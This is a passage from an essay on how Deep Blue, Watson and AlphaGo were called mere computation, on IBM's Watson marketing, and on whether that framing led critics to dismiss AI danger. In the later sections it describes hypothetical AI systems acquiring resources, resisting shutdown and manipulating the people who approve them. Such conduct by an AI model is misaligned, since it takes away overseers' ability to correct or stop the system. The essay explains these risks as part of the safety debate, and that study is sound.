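The linguist Noam Chomsky dismissed Watson as a bigger steamroller. This is misleading as a claim about method, because Watson's large computer made it faster, not more accurate. On one processor, the same program would have given the same answers two hours later. Deep Blue, by contrast, would have chosen worse moves on a slower machine, because it could not have searched as deeply in the time allowed. Chomsky's comparison works better as a claim about understanding, since a steamroller can flatten a road better than any person without knowing what a road is.

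Boris Katz of MIT, who had built an earlier question-answering system, said in MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) that IBM had used several known techniques, including plain keyword search, but had executed them "an order of magnitude better than everyone else did". He thought the most important part of Watson's design was its ability to judge between thousands of candidate answers. He called Watson a great achievement but "not yet the holy grail", and said that mistakes such as its answer "Toronto" showed it was not capable of anything like human cognition.

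John Searle argued in the Wall Street Journal that Watson lacked understanding, under the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'" and a subheading that called the program ingenious. The blog post *Just FYI* quotes a later passage in which Searle repeats his Chinese Room argument and applies it to Watson. In one sense the headline is wrong, because Watson's software tracked the scores and played differently once no opponent could catch up. Searle would answer that the scores meant nothing to Watson and that it had no experience of winning.

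Sean Kelly of Harvard and Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, responded to the match in *Watson Still Can't Think* (2011). They called the victory impressive but argued that Watson had no sense of relevance, because nothing matters to a computer. Watson's Toronto answer is a good example of what they meant. But their explanation goes further than the evidence, since a program might be able to learn when a category is essential without caring about anything.

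The literary scholar Stanley Fish mainly criticised Watson's narrow scope. Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool* reports his view that Watson "does not come within a million miles" of replicating everyday human thought. This was true, since Watson could not have planned a holiday or noticed that a friend was upset. But it was less narrow than Deep Blue, which could not have coped with a small change to the rules of chess. The team tried Watson's design on questions from TREC, a research competition with simpler questions and different sources. In 2008 it got about 35 per cent right without any adaptation. After a few weeks' work it passed 60 per cent, beating systems built for that competition. The design therefore worked beyond *Jeopardy!*, although both tasks involve finding short factual answers in text.

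Fish excused Watson's builders, who he said were careful not to claim that it simulated human thought. He blamed the people in charge of AI hype, who he thought enjoyed frightening the public with the fiction of a thinking machine.

Markoff reported that people had asked Ferrucci whether Watson was HAL, the computer in *2001*. Ferrucci said HAL was "not the focus" and compared Watson to the computer in *Star Trek*, which answers questions and asks useful ones in return. Like IBM's joke about HAL in 1997, this was a claim about control, and it was reasonable for a machine that only answered clues and placed bets. But Watson did not always behave as its makers expected. Ferrucci said of Watson's answer "Toronto", "We failed to deeply understand what was going on there." Each test run produced over 10 gigabytes of data, so the team had to build tools to follow what the system was doing. This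 did not make Watson dangerous, but people could know that its method was only computation and still be unable to predict its answers.

On his last answer of the match, Jennings wrote, "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords," a joke from *The Simpsons*. He also worried about jobs, which a machine can take over without understanding anything. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* quotes him as saying that quiz contestant might be the first job Watson made redundant but would not be the last.

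Some experts were simply impressed. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, asked who would have thought twenty years earlier that this was possible. His remark is compatible with nearly everything the critics said, because he was comparing Watson with earlier programs and they were comparing it with people.

### Selling "cognitive computing"

In 1997 IBM had played down Deep Blue, denying that it used AI and saying that it reacted rather than thought. The company made much bolder claims for Watson. *Computing, Cognition, and the Future of Knowing*, an IBM paper distributed by the Computing Research Association, calls Watson the world's first cognitive system and says the technology may be our only chance to help tackle problems such as cancer and climate change. IBM still avoided the term "AI" when it set up a Watson business unit in 2014 to sell "cognitive computing".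 KMWorld's *AI* says that people then considered "AI" too strong, but "cognitive" is hardly more modest, since it means having to do with thinking and knowing.

Some of IBM's marketing was fair. In a technical guide, IBM promised customers a set of answers ranked by confidence, instead of the list of places to look that a keyword search returns. Watson had produced such ranked answers on *Jeopardy!* But in 2015 IBM said that cognitive systems such as Watson "understand, reason and learn". One of its executives, Ann Rubin, told companies that they could "outthink cancer". In a television advertisement, Watson told Bob Dylan that it could read 800 million pages a second and that the themes of his songs included "time passes" and "love fades".

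This infuriated Roger Schank, whose group at Yale had written the story-reading programs that Searle discussed in the original Chinese Room paper, and who had published *The Cognitive Computer* in 1984. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, Schank (2015) wrote, "I will say it clearly: Watson is a fraud." He accepted that Watson might be useful to some people, and directed the charge at IBM's advertisements. He said that anyone who remembered the 1960s knew Dylan as a protest singer, but that a computer that counted words would miss this because the songs seldom name the war or the movement they are about. He argued that reasoning requires goals, plans, past experience and some grasp of what other people believe. He said that Watson would not infer a risk of suicide from a friend buying a lot of sleeping pills, as a person would.

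Schank described Watson's method inaccurately. Watson did much more than count words, and it would have found directly in the encyclopedias it used that Dylan wrote protest songs. Schank also accused IBM of lying, but gave no evidence of what its executives believed. His case against IBM's phrase "understand, reason and learn" was much stronger. Watson learned in the sense that it adjusted its weights using old clues, and it reasoned in a limited way when it used dates to rule out Thoreau. But IBM had shown nothing to support a general claim of understanding, and a customer would reasonably take the phrase to describe much more than a system that ranks short answers.

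The health-care products were the most serious test of these promises. IBM planned to announce an assistant for doctors the day after the final broadcast. The assistant, developed with Columbia University and the University of Maryland, might be available in as little as 18 months. IBM began working with cancer centres in 2012. Science-Based Medicine's *IBM Watson versus cancer* quotes one of them, Memorial Sloan Kettering, describing the product as "a cognitive computing system" to support doctors as they consider treatments.

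The work went much more slowly than the publicity suggested. Another cancer centre, MD Anderson, paid $39.2 million for its Watson project and then put it on hold, according to a Forbes article described in DataRobot's *Is Watson IBM's Mainframe Moment?*. IBM's spokesperson called the project a successful piece of research. Darrow (2017), in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?*, wrote that Watson had been "very long on promise" since *Jeopardy!* but that it was unclear how much profit or new business it had brought. The blog post *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) noted that by February 2021 the Wall Street Journal was reporting IBM's retreat from Watson in health care. These commercial failures are hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that could outthink cancer, although they are not a measure of how often Watson's medical advice was wrong.

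There were good reasons to expect Watson to struggle with medicine. A *Jeopardy!* clue has one short answer, which usually appears in an encyclopedia, and the team had 25,000 old clues with known answers to learn from. Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *WatsonPaths* that medical questions often describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment, so IBM's researchers had to extend the system to break such cases into parts. On the quiz, Watson could skip the hardest 30 per cent of clues, get 15 per cent of the rest wrong and still play at a champion's level. A doctor cannot skip difficult patients, and the harm from a wrong treatment may far outweigh the benefit of a right one.

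Watson's builders described its abilities more carefully than its marketers did in material such as the Bob Dylan advertisement. Ferrucci and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the quiz did not cover every aspect of question answering and would not settle the subject as Deep Blue might have settled chess. After the match, Murdock and Tesauro wrote that human-level conversation, like HAL's in films, remained "elusive and daunting".

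## Did calling AI mere computation lead people to dismiss its dangers?

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that machines far more capable than people might one day destroy humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave similar warnings. Some well-known writers and researchers replied that AI was only a tool, and several mentioned Deep Blue or Watson. They gave their reasons in print, so readers can check whether their view of how AI worked led them to conclude that it was safe, or whether they simply held both views.

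### Searle's argument from consciousness

John Searle drew the conclusion most openly in his review of Bostrom's book, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, in The New York Review of Books of October 9, 2014. In passages reproduced in New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), he pointed out that "computer" once meant a person who did calculations. He argued that a person adding 2 and 2 really is computing, whatever anyone else thinks, while a pocket calculator only goes through electrical changes that count as addition because people interpret them that way.

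He took the same view of Deep Blue. To play and win, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess and that, say, a knight was threatening his queen. Deep Blue was conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess at all. He had already denied, with the Chess Room, that the machine understood the game. Now he went on to argue that people had nothing to fear from such machines:

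1. A computer only computes, and computation does not produce consciousness.
2. Without consciousness, a machine cannot have real motives.
3. A machine could turn on people by itself only if it had real motives.
4. So there is no real danger of computers turning on people by themselves, however capable they become.

Searle thought computers could be dangerous, and he found it easy to imagine someone programming robots to kill every person they saw. He also accepted that artificial hardware might one day be conscious. But he thought a computer model of a brain would have no mind, just as a computer model of a heart pumps no blood. His reassurance therefore applied only to machines that merely compute and that nobody has programmed to do harm.

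Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin replied within weeks in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014). He wrote that Searle had things backwards, because the danger of AI "is in its behavior", whether or not the machine is conscious. Google had put great effort into making its self-driving cars safe, though not because the cars might be malicious. Hibbard also described ways a much more capable machine could go wrong without malice. A machine built to seek approval, for example, might change the people who give the approval instead of doing what they wanted.

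Searle had considered this objection in the review. He agreed that the right behaviour was enough for many purposes, and that nobody need care whether a computer that flies planes or wins at chess is conscious. But he thought that people who feared a *malicious* superintelligence needed the malice to be real. His concession about behaviour weakens his case a good deal. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without wanting to, so a machine can achieve something difficult against a determined opponent, without any motive in Searle's sense. He gave no reason why doing harm should be different, except when the harm is malicious by definition.

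### How a machine could do harm without motives

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained how such harm could come about. He was answering other sceptics, but his argument bears directly on Searle's. He said his main worry was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A high-quality decision here is one that scores well on the measure the designers gave the machine. If the measure leaves out something people care about, a machine that is good at raising the score may sacrifice it.

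Suppose a program divides a factory's 100 workers between production, maintenance and safety checks, and is scored only on the goods produced that week. As long as each extra worker adds something to output, it gets the best score by putting all 100 on production. Russell stated the general rule that if a system's score depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. The factory program would assign nobody to safety checks without any hostility toward the workers, and even if Searle is right that it has no motives at all.

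The owners could add safety to the score, but they would have to think of it first, and Russell thought human values were very difficult to write down completely. He added that a sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task. The factory example shows that a machine without real motives can cause harm its makers never intended, though it doesn't show that a machine could ever do so on a scale that threatened humanity.

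Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe, used Searle's own example, Deep Blue, to argue against him. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, he asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue is steering a robotic knight that could crush them. They would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so, and would not care whether it was literally playing chess. Bensinger wrote that Bostrom was imagining something like Deep Blue, but skilled at arranging physical things in general instead of chess pieces.

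He also gave a real case of software causing harm without resentment. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million.

Bostrom had already addressed Searle's objection in the book. He wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience. In a footnote he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have genuine thoughts about things, but said the question seemed irrelevant to the book. Bensinger noted that Searle's review mentions neither passage.

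Bostrom could therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that computers have no consciousness or real motives. He, Hibbard, Russell and Bensinger all deny that a machine would need real motives to harm people. Searle could reply that he had only ruled out machines that *intend* to destroy us. His argument would then be valid, but Bostrom's book is mostly about machines that are indifferent to people.

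Searle's argument does depend on calling AI mere computation, because his reassurance rests entirely on the claim that computers have no minds. But the argument requires that computers lack understanding, not that they rely on brute force. He held this view long before Bostrom's book. According to The Spokesman-Review, he told the New York Times in 1996 that the worry about machines taking over was "crazy" and that Deep Blue was "a hunk of junk that somebody's designed".

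### The argument from narrowness

Other critics focused less on consciousness than on how little each machine could do. They argued that every AI success so far had been narrow, that the next ones would be too, at least for a very long time, and that a narrow machine cannot threaten humanity.

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose company made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made the fullest case against worrying about AI in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). He told readers to relax, and called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people had seen real progress in one part of AI and assumed the rest would soon follow. The Roomba, he said, perhaps had more will of its own than any other robot in the world. It came out on schedule, found its way around the furniture and circled over dirty patches until they were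 clean. Yet it didn't know that houses existed, and it couldn't tell a person from any other obstacle.

Brooks then asked what would happen if someone connected "an IBM Watson like understanding of the world" to a robot. He answered that nobody was really trying, because the technical difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. He described Watson more generously than most critics did, crediting it with some understanding of the world rather than calling it lookup. He was calm because nobody had connected this understanding to anything that could act.

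He argued that, to succeed, a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He expected each of these to be much harder to achieve than landing an aircraft on a branch as birds do, which engineers had managed only recently, more than a century after the first powered flights.

Brooks did not mention Deep Blue in the 2014 essay, but he did a few months later, when the website Edge asked contributors what they thought about machines that think. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) began with the 1997 match. Brooks said that chess programs perform better than any person but have nowhere near human competence at chess. They cannot explain why one kind of move is better than another, except by pointing to the positions that follow,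 and they don't know that they are playing a game. He concluded that making brute-force programs stronger "gets us no closer to competence in chess".

His other example was a program that labels photographs. It can correctly report a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might also label a grotesque collage of baby parts as a baby, and it could not tell a robot how to pick the baby up. Brooks argued that people who see such a performance assume the machine has the abilities a person would need for it. He ended by saying that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared them to seeing a better car engine and expecting warp drive. Brooks was explicitly arguing from the way machines play chess to the conclusion that people had no good reason to fear them.

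### Testing it

Brooks was right to correct anyone who thought Deep Blue's victory meant that general AI was near, but the flaw in their reasoning doesn't mean that general AI is centuries away.

The narrow successes are also weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. Suppose someone in 2014 is wondering whether it will arrive in 2035 or in 2235. Every success up to 2014 would have been narrow in either case, so a person who thought the two dates equally likely before hearing about Deep Blue and Watson should still think so afterwards.

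A trend towards broader systems, or the lack of one, would be better evidence. The record on this was mixed. Watson was broader than Deep Blue, but it still only found short factual answers in text. Brooks had better evidence in the long history of attempts to give machines common sense. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, for instance, had spent decades writing down everyday knowledge as millions of logical sentences, and still had no program with even a simple understanding of the world.

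Even so, some of what Brooks reported should have made him less confident. In the Edge answer he noted that the photograph-labelling program was much better than researchers would have predicted five years earlier. It relied on backpropagation, a thirty-year-old learning method that many researchers had at times been sure had no future. In the 2014 essay he cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found experts no more reliable than anyone else. "To me that says that no one knows, they just guess," he wrote, and in the next paragraph he predicted that in thirty years, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, found this curious and replied that if nobody knows, people should not be very confident of a late date either.

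As a precedent, Russell's essay cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on September 11, 1933, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This one case shows how little warning a breakthrough may give, though not that experts are usually wrong in this way. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), Russell thought that a convincing argument that AI had a more than infinitesimal chance of ending the world was enough to justify working on the problem, even without proof that it would happen.

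Many of the critics also assumed that anyone who worried about superintelligence must think it was close. Searle wrote that Bostrom was warning of machines that would arrive "soon", but Bostrom was more cautious about dates than many experts. In a 2013 survey of the most cited AI researchers, the median date for an even chance that machines could do most human jobs as well as a typical person was 2050, and the median date for a 90 per cent chance was 2070. Bostrom thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would not arrive by 2075, or even by 2100. Bensinger explained that a late date need not be comforting, because people would still have a problem if general AI were 200 years away but *safe* general AI would take 250.

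The novelist Ramez Naam had a better reason for expecting AI to stay narrow. He argued in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that very little work was going into human-like general AI because there was little incentive to build it. This argument proposes a cause for the pattern, which someone could check by tracking investment. It would stop holding as soon as a company found that a more general system was also more profitable.

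The remaining step, that a narrow machine can't threaten humanity, is largely true, because such a machine can't cope once people respond in a way it wasn't built to handle. Knight Capital's code was as narrow as Deep Blue and still did things nobody at the firm intended. But it could only trade shares, so the damage was only financial.

### Other statements that there was nothing to fear

Critics had been giving this kind of reassurance since 1996, though not all of them based it on Deep Blue or Watson. That year, Paul Saffo advised against losing any sleep "just yet", which limited his reassurance to the near future, and he gave no argument based on how Deep Blue worked.

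The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter went much further in an article for Time, published during the 1997 rematch. He wrote that Deep Blue played chess for the same reason that a toaster toasts, because people designed it to, and added, "Computers do what we make them do, period." Following the philosopher Paul Ziff, he assumed this control and used it to argue that no computer could ever have a mind, rather than inferring it from the machine's lack of one. Drew McDermott noticed at the time that many people were "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. A belief about AI's progress is not quite the same as a belief about its danger, but McDermott's remark shows how quickly people went from judging Deep Blue to judging later machines.

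Watson got a similar response. The day after the match, The New Atlantis described it as "essentially search engine technology" with some language processing added, and joked that if this was the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake people, it was "damned underwhelming". Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, a column on why the Singularity is not near, opens with the question of whether Watson knew that it had won or felt any pride. This is an odd way to open an argument about when the Singularity will come, because a machine could overtake people without feeling pride.

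Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* was about when human-level AI would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, he argued that it would need new software as well as faster hardware. Researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, copy it or build an equivalent from scratch, and he did not expect this by 2045. In 2014 he founded the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, partly to counter the message that AI could menace the human race, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*.

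Oren Etzioni, the institute's chief executive, made that case in December 2014. UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that saying AI will start doing what it wants "is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". He also pointed out that programs of the time could not pass science tests for ten-year-olds, and he worried that unjustified fear would lead people to restrict a technology that could save lives. The extracts mention neither Deep Blue nor Watson, but Searle and Gelernter had made the same comparison between Deep Blue and a calculator. In a later lecture, Etzioni called AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go champion in 2016, "a fancy calculator".

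Etzioni was right that a machine does not get its own goals just by becoming more intelligent. But people can give it a goal and leave it to work, as they do with a Roomba that cleans the floor without anyone pressing a button each time. In his book, Bostrom considers a machine that, like a calculator, only does arithmetic, in this case computing the digits of pi. If it were capable enough and its only aim was to find as many digits as possible, it would have reason to acquire more computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off. Ordinary calculators don't do this only because of how people have built them, so their behavior isn't evidence about intelligent machines in general.

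The computer scientist Jaron Lanier described Deep Blue's victory in *Why the Deep Blues?* as an accomplishment "performed by people, not machines". *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier 2014) extended the idea to newer systems. Lanier said that companies present their programs as magical characters, as IBM had done with Deep Blue, and so hide the people whose work the programs depend on. Automatic translation, for instance, uses examples from millions of human translators, who are not paid for them. He thought the fear of superintelligence was a new version of an old religious idea, and that it distracted people from this economic injustice.

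Lanier also made an argument about danger that did not depend on any of this. He imagined cheap drones that fly around killing people, and thought it would make no difference whether terrorists or an AI program controlled them. Since the drones do the harm, he thought society should concentrate on them. This is consistent with Hibbard and Russell's view that consciousness is irrelevant. But Lanier was wrong to conclude that the AI would be "of little importance". Kasparov and Deep Blue started each game with the same 16 pieces, and the result depended on who chose the better moves. Similarly, a more capable controller could do more harm with the same drones, and could find ways around the precautions people took.

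The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi made the link as directly as Brooks did. In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, he wrote that people used to think they were smart because they could play chess, and "now a phone plays better than a chess master". He compared such devices to toasters and dishwashers, which do a job well without any intelligence. He concluded that "any apocalyptic vision of AI is just silly". He thought the real danger was that people would misuse their technology.

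But Floridi also emphasised that machines with no understanding were outperforming people at more and more tasks, and that people had rearranged the world to suit them. He agreed with Searle about machine minds but disagreed that philosophers could ignore everything else about computers. On Russell's account, people should be careful with exactly this kind of machine, one that is very capable but has no understanding and works in a world arranged for it.

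### People who said it was only calculating and still expected trouble

Charles Krauthammer's 1997 column *Be Afraid*, published two weeks after the rematch, shows that people could describe Deep Blue as mere computation and still be frightened. He wrote that computers "do not reason. They do not think. They simply calculate." He even denied that Deep Blue was artificial intelligence, since its makers had not tried to copy human thinking.

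The second game scared Krauthammer. Kasparov had kept the position closed, with little contact between the two sides, because computers usually played aimlessly when there was nothing to calculate. Deep Blue slowly squeezed him and won anyway, and one grandmaster commentator could not say where Kasparov had gone wrong. Krauthammer concluded that enough calculation could turn into something that looked like intuition. He thought the same must have happened as the brain evolved, since a neuron has no intuition either.

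For Krauthammer, the scariest moment came when someone asked Murray Campbell about one of Deep Blue's moves. Campbell said that it searched billions of possibilities, so "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Krauthammer added that Deep Blue did not always make the same move in the same position. Its processors exchanged messages in a slightly different order each time, which could change the result, whereas a pocket calculator always gives 42 for seven times six. In the Washington Examiner version of the column, he wrote that such machines would "grow ever beyond our control, even our understanding".

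Campbell's admission supports only part of that. The team could not always fully explain a move, but they could still change the machine's weights between games or switch it off. The admission does count against Gelernter's statement that computers do what we make them do. Deep Blue's makers set it the goal of winning and wrote the rules for scoring positions, but they did not choose its moves. Russell's argument is about this gap between setting a goal and choosing the actions. The gap was harmless in chess because Deep Blue could do nothing worse than make a bad move.

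Krauthammer thought general intelligence might take decades, and that machines would perhaps take a few centuries more to have a will of their own. Brooks gave a similar figure for malevolent AI and told everyone to relax, but the long timetable didn't reassure Krauthammer. He also suspected that computers would never feel anything, which worried him because he thought a powerful being with no feelings would be the most terrifying kind.

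Eliezer Yudkowsky, who soon afterwards helped to found the institute that Bensinger later worked for, was just as dismissive of Deep Blue. In *Re: Deep Blue - white paper*, a 1999 message to an email list, he acknowledged that the machine could follow some lines very deeply, but wrote that "in the end it was simply brute force that crushed Kasparov". He called its play "an autonomic process that happened to play chess", like a heartbeat rather than a thought. His signature included the words "Heading for Singularity". Yudkowsky expected superintelligence and was looking forward to it at the time; his warnings came later. He did not think Deep Blue was a step towards superintelligence, so he could dismiss the machine without becoming less confident about the future.

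Bostrom also redescribed chess, writing in *Superintelligence* that it had "turned out to be achievable by means of surprisingly simple programs". Brooks took the simplicity of chess programs as a sign of how much was still missing, but Bostrom took it as a reminder that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated may have a simple solution. He thought the opposite was probably more common.

The table also includes Ford and Hayes, who called Deep Blue an intelligent tool, and Kasparov, who said in 1996 that he sensed signs of intelligence in it.

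| Who | Description of the machine | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Deep Blue does not literally play chess | No danger from computers acting by themselves |
| Gelernter | Like a toaster | Computers do what people make them do |
| Brooks | Brute force, with no competence at chess | Fears have no good basis |
| Lanier | People's work, presented as a machine's | Fear of AI is a distraction |
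| Floridi | No cleverer than a toaster | Apocalyptic fears are silly |
| Krauthammer | Simply calculates | Be afraid |
| Yudkowsky | Simply brute force | Expected superintelligence, and later warned of it |
| Bostrom | Chess needed only simple programs | Superintelligence could destroy humanity |
| Ford and Hayes | Intelligent | A tool that extends human abilities |
| Kasparov | Shows signs of intelligence | Scared by what he could not understand |

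Kasparov's row is the weakest evidence in the table because he was talking about his chess opponent, not the fate of humanity. But people who belittled the machine disagreed with each other about the danger, and so did people who gave it credit. The table can't show how common each combination of views was, because it includes only people who happened to discuss both subjects.

Brooks's views are especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI effect caused complacency. He had complained about the effect himself in 2002, yet he was still among the calmest people in the debate. His confidence is better explained by his experience of building robots and seeing how hard it was to make them do simple things.

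### How much influence the descriptions had

There is some direct evidence that these arguments persuaded people. Peter Levine, a professor at Tufts University, summarised Searle's review in a blog post, *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, and concluded that the best computers were no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up against us. He suggested that people put these worries aside and concentrate on the evil results of human behaviour, such as climate change and terrorism. Motherboard, a technology news site, said that Brooks had made an "excellent case" against fear-mongering.

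Ned O'Gorman, who teaches communication at the University of Illinois, reacted differently. He found much of Searle's review persuasive and agreed that computers have no psychological life and are only well-designed circuits. But he wrote in The Hedgehog Review (2014) that he did not find this very reassuring, because people already treat computers as if they had beliefs and desires, which he thought was the greater danger. Neither Levine nor O'Gorman said what he believed before reading Searle, so it's hard to tell whether the review changed their minds.

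The wish to dismiss AI's dangers may also have led people to call it mere computation. In a 2007 article for MIT Technology Review, Daniel Dennett discussed people who insist that Kasparov must play chess in an entirely different way from a computer, and asked what could make them so sure: "Wishful thinking? Fear?" Someone who finds the idea of dangerous machines upsetting has a motive for calling them calculators. If that was the reason, they would have found some other reassurance had the machine worked differently. The description and the lack of concern may also share a cause. An engineer who has spent years watching programs fail will tend to describe them by their mechanism and not to be afraid of them.

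It is unclear how many experts believed that AI would stay narrow. Markoff (2016) reported in the New York Times that most AI researchers still discounted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Yet in the 2013 survey the typical leading researcher gave machines an even chance of doing most human jobs by 2050. A researcher could consistently expect general AI within a few decades and doubt that it would then rapidly surpass people. Such a researcher would not believe that AI would always stay narrow, and might or might not think the machines would be dangerous.

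In their published arguments, Searle, Brooks and Floridi each used a description of how machines work as part of their case against worrying about AI. That doesn't show that any of them would have been worried without it, and it is even weaker evidence about the wider public. If relabelling AI's successes left the field with only its failures, as Korf feared, it may have lowered the expectations of people who never read Searle or wrote about superintelligence. To measure that effect, researchers would have had to ask ordinary people before 2015 how dangerous they thought AI could become, explain to half of them how Deep Blue chose its moves, and then ask everyone again.

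## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: when the machine learned the game itself

After Deep Blue, Go became the usual answer to Paul Saffo's question about the next measure. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The first player has 361 possible moves, compared with 20 in chess. Evaluating a position was also harder. Deep Blue's programmers could write down thousands of features that matter in chess, but nobody had found similar features that worked for Go, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning.

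In January 2016 Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at full-sized Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) noted that no program had done this before and that people had thought it was at least a decade away. In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

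### How the programs chose their moves

AlphaGo combined a search with two neural networks. A neural network is a formula with many numbers, which a training program adjusts until the output fits a set of examples. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explained that the policy network suggested likely moves so that the search could ignore the rest, much as in Shannon's type B strategy. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, so the search could stop well before the end of the game. It served the same purpose as Deep Blue's evaluation function, but was learned from examples instead of written by hand.

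DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict 57 per cent of their moves, compared with the previous record of 44 per cent. The network then improved by playing thousands of games against versions of itself. Without any search, it could already beat the best earlier Go programs, which searched enormous trees.

John McCarthy believed that a program could not play Go well without dividing up the board as people do. AlphaGo's networks detected the same local patterns all over the board, which may be part of what he had in mind, but nobody programmed them to split a position into separate battles.

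AlphaZero, announced in December 2017, did without the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and let it play against itself, starting with random moves. It had a single network, which took in a position and produced a probability for each move, p, and an expected result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search guided by these numbers then produced better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game the program knew the actual result, z, and it adjusted the network to reduce this error:

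(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages very large weights. Suppose the network predicts a result, v, of 0.2 and gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B 40 per cent. The search gives A 30 per cent and B 70 per cent, and the player loses, which counts as −1. The first term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44, and the second is about 0.79. Lowering v reduces the first term, and shifting probability from A to B reduces the second. Next time, the network's initial probabilities will be closer to those the search produced, and a search that starts from better probabilities can find better moves.

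### Fewer positions, better moves

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine with an alpha-beta search like Deep Blue's. In a 100-game match, the fully trained AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. At a minute per move, that is about 4.8 million positions against 4.2 billion, so Stockfish examined 875 times as many, yet it won no games. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the match is a rough guide to how much stronger AlphaZero was, but AlphaZero plainly did not win by examining more positions. Silver and colleagues called its search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach" and credited the idea to Shannon. That description is fair as a comparison with Stockfish, although 4.8 million positions is still about 100,000 times the 44 that de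 Groot's master considered.

AlphaZero needed a great deal of computing. Its training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games alone, and evaluating a position with a large network takes far more arithmetic than evaluating it with a conventional engine. Infostory's *Deep Blue and Deep Learning* (2018) is subtitled "It's all About Brute Force". That is true of both machines if "brute force" means a lot of computing, though in that sense the phrase no longer describes how a machine picks a move.

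Stockfish continued to use conventional search like Deep Blue's, but its programmers later added a small neural network that had learned to evaluate positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) still ranked it as the strongest chess engine.

### Deep Blue becomes the brute-force machine

DeepMind promoted AlphaGo partly by contrasting it with Deep Blue. Silver and Hassabis wrote that Deep Blue had "searched by brute force" over thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo, and that AlphaGo "isn't just an 'expert' system" with hand-written rules. IBM had described Deep Blue in much the same two ways in 1997. Comparing the number of positions was reasonable, but it left out Deep Blue's selective search and chess knowledge. DeepMind was fairer in its technical paper on AlphaZero, which credited Stockfish and similar programs, including Deep Blue,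 with "a large number of clever heuristics".

Many people saw AlphaGo's victory as the start of something new. The Computer History Museum presents it as a sign of the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It also cites the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who called the match China's "Sputnik moment" and argued that it led the country to spend billions on AI. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019), which compares the publicity around the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches, found that DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a cooperative, "un-humanlike" form of AI. DeepMind had called its search human-like. The two descriptions are compatible, since a program can select moves as people do and still choose ones that no person would.

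Haenlein and Kaplan (2019), two business professors, went furthest in reclassifying Deep Blue. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* defines AI as the ability to interpret data, learn from it and use what was learned to reach goals "through flexible adaptation". Although the paper itself describes the AI effect, it classes Deep Blue as an expert system, a collection of if-then rules, and concludes that such systems are "technically speaking not true AI". AlphaGo qualified under this definition because it had learned from data.

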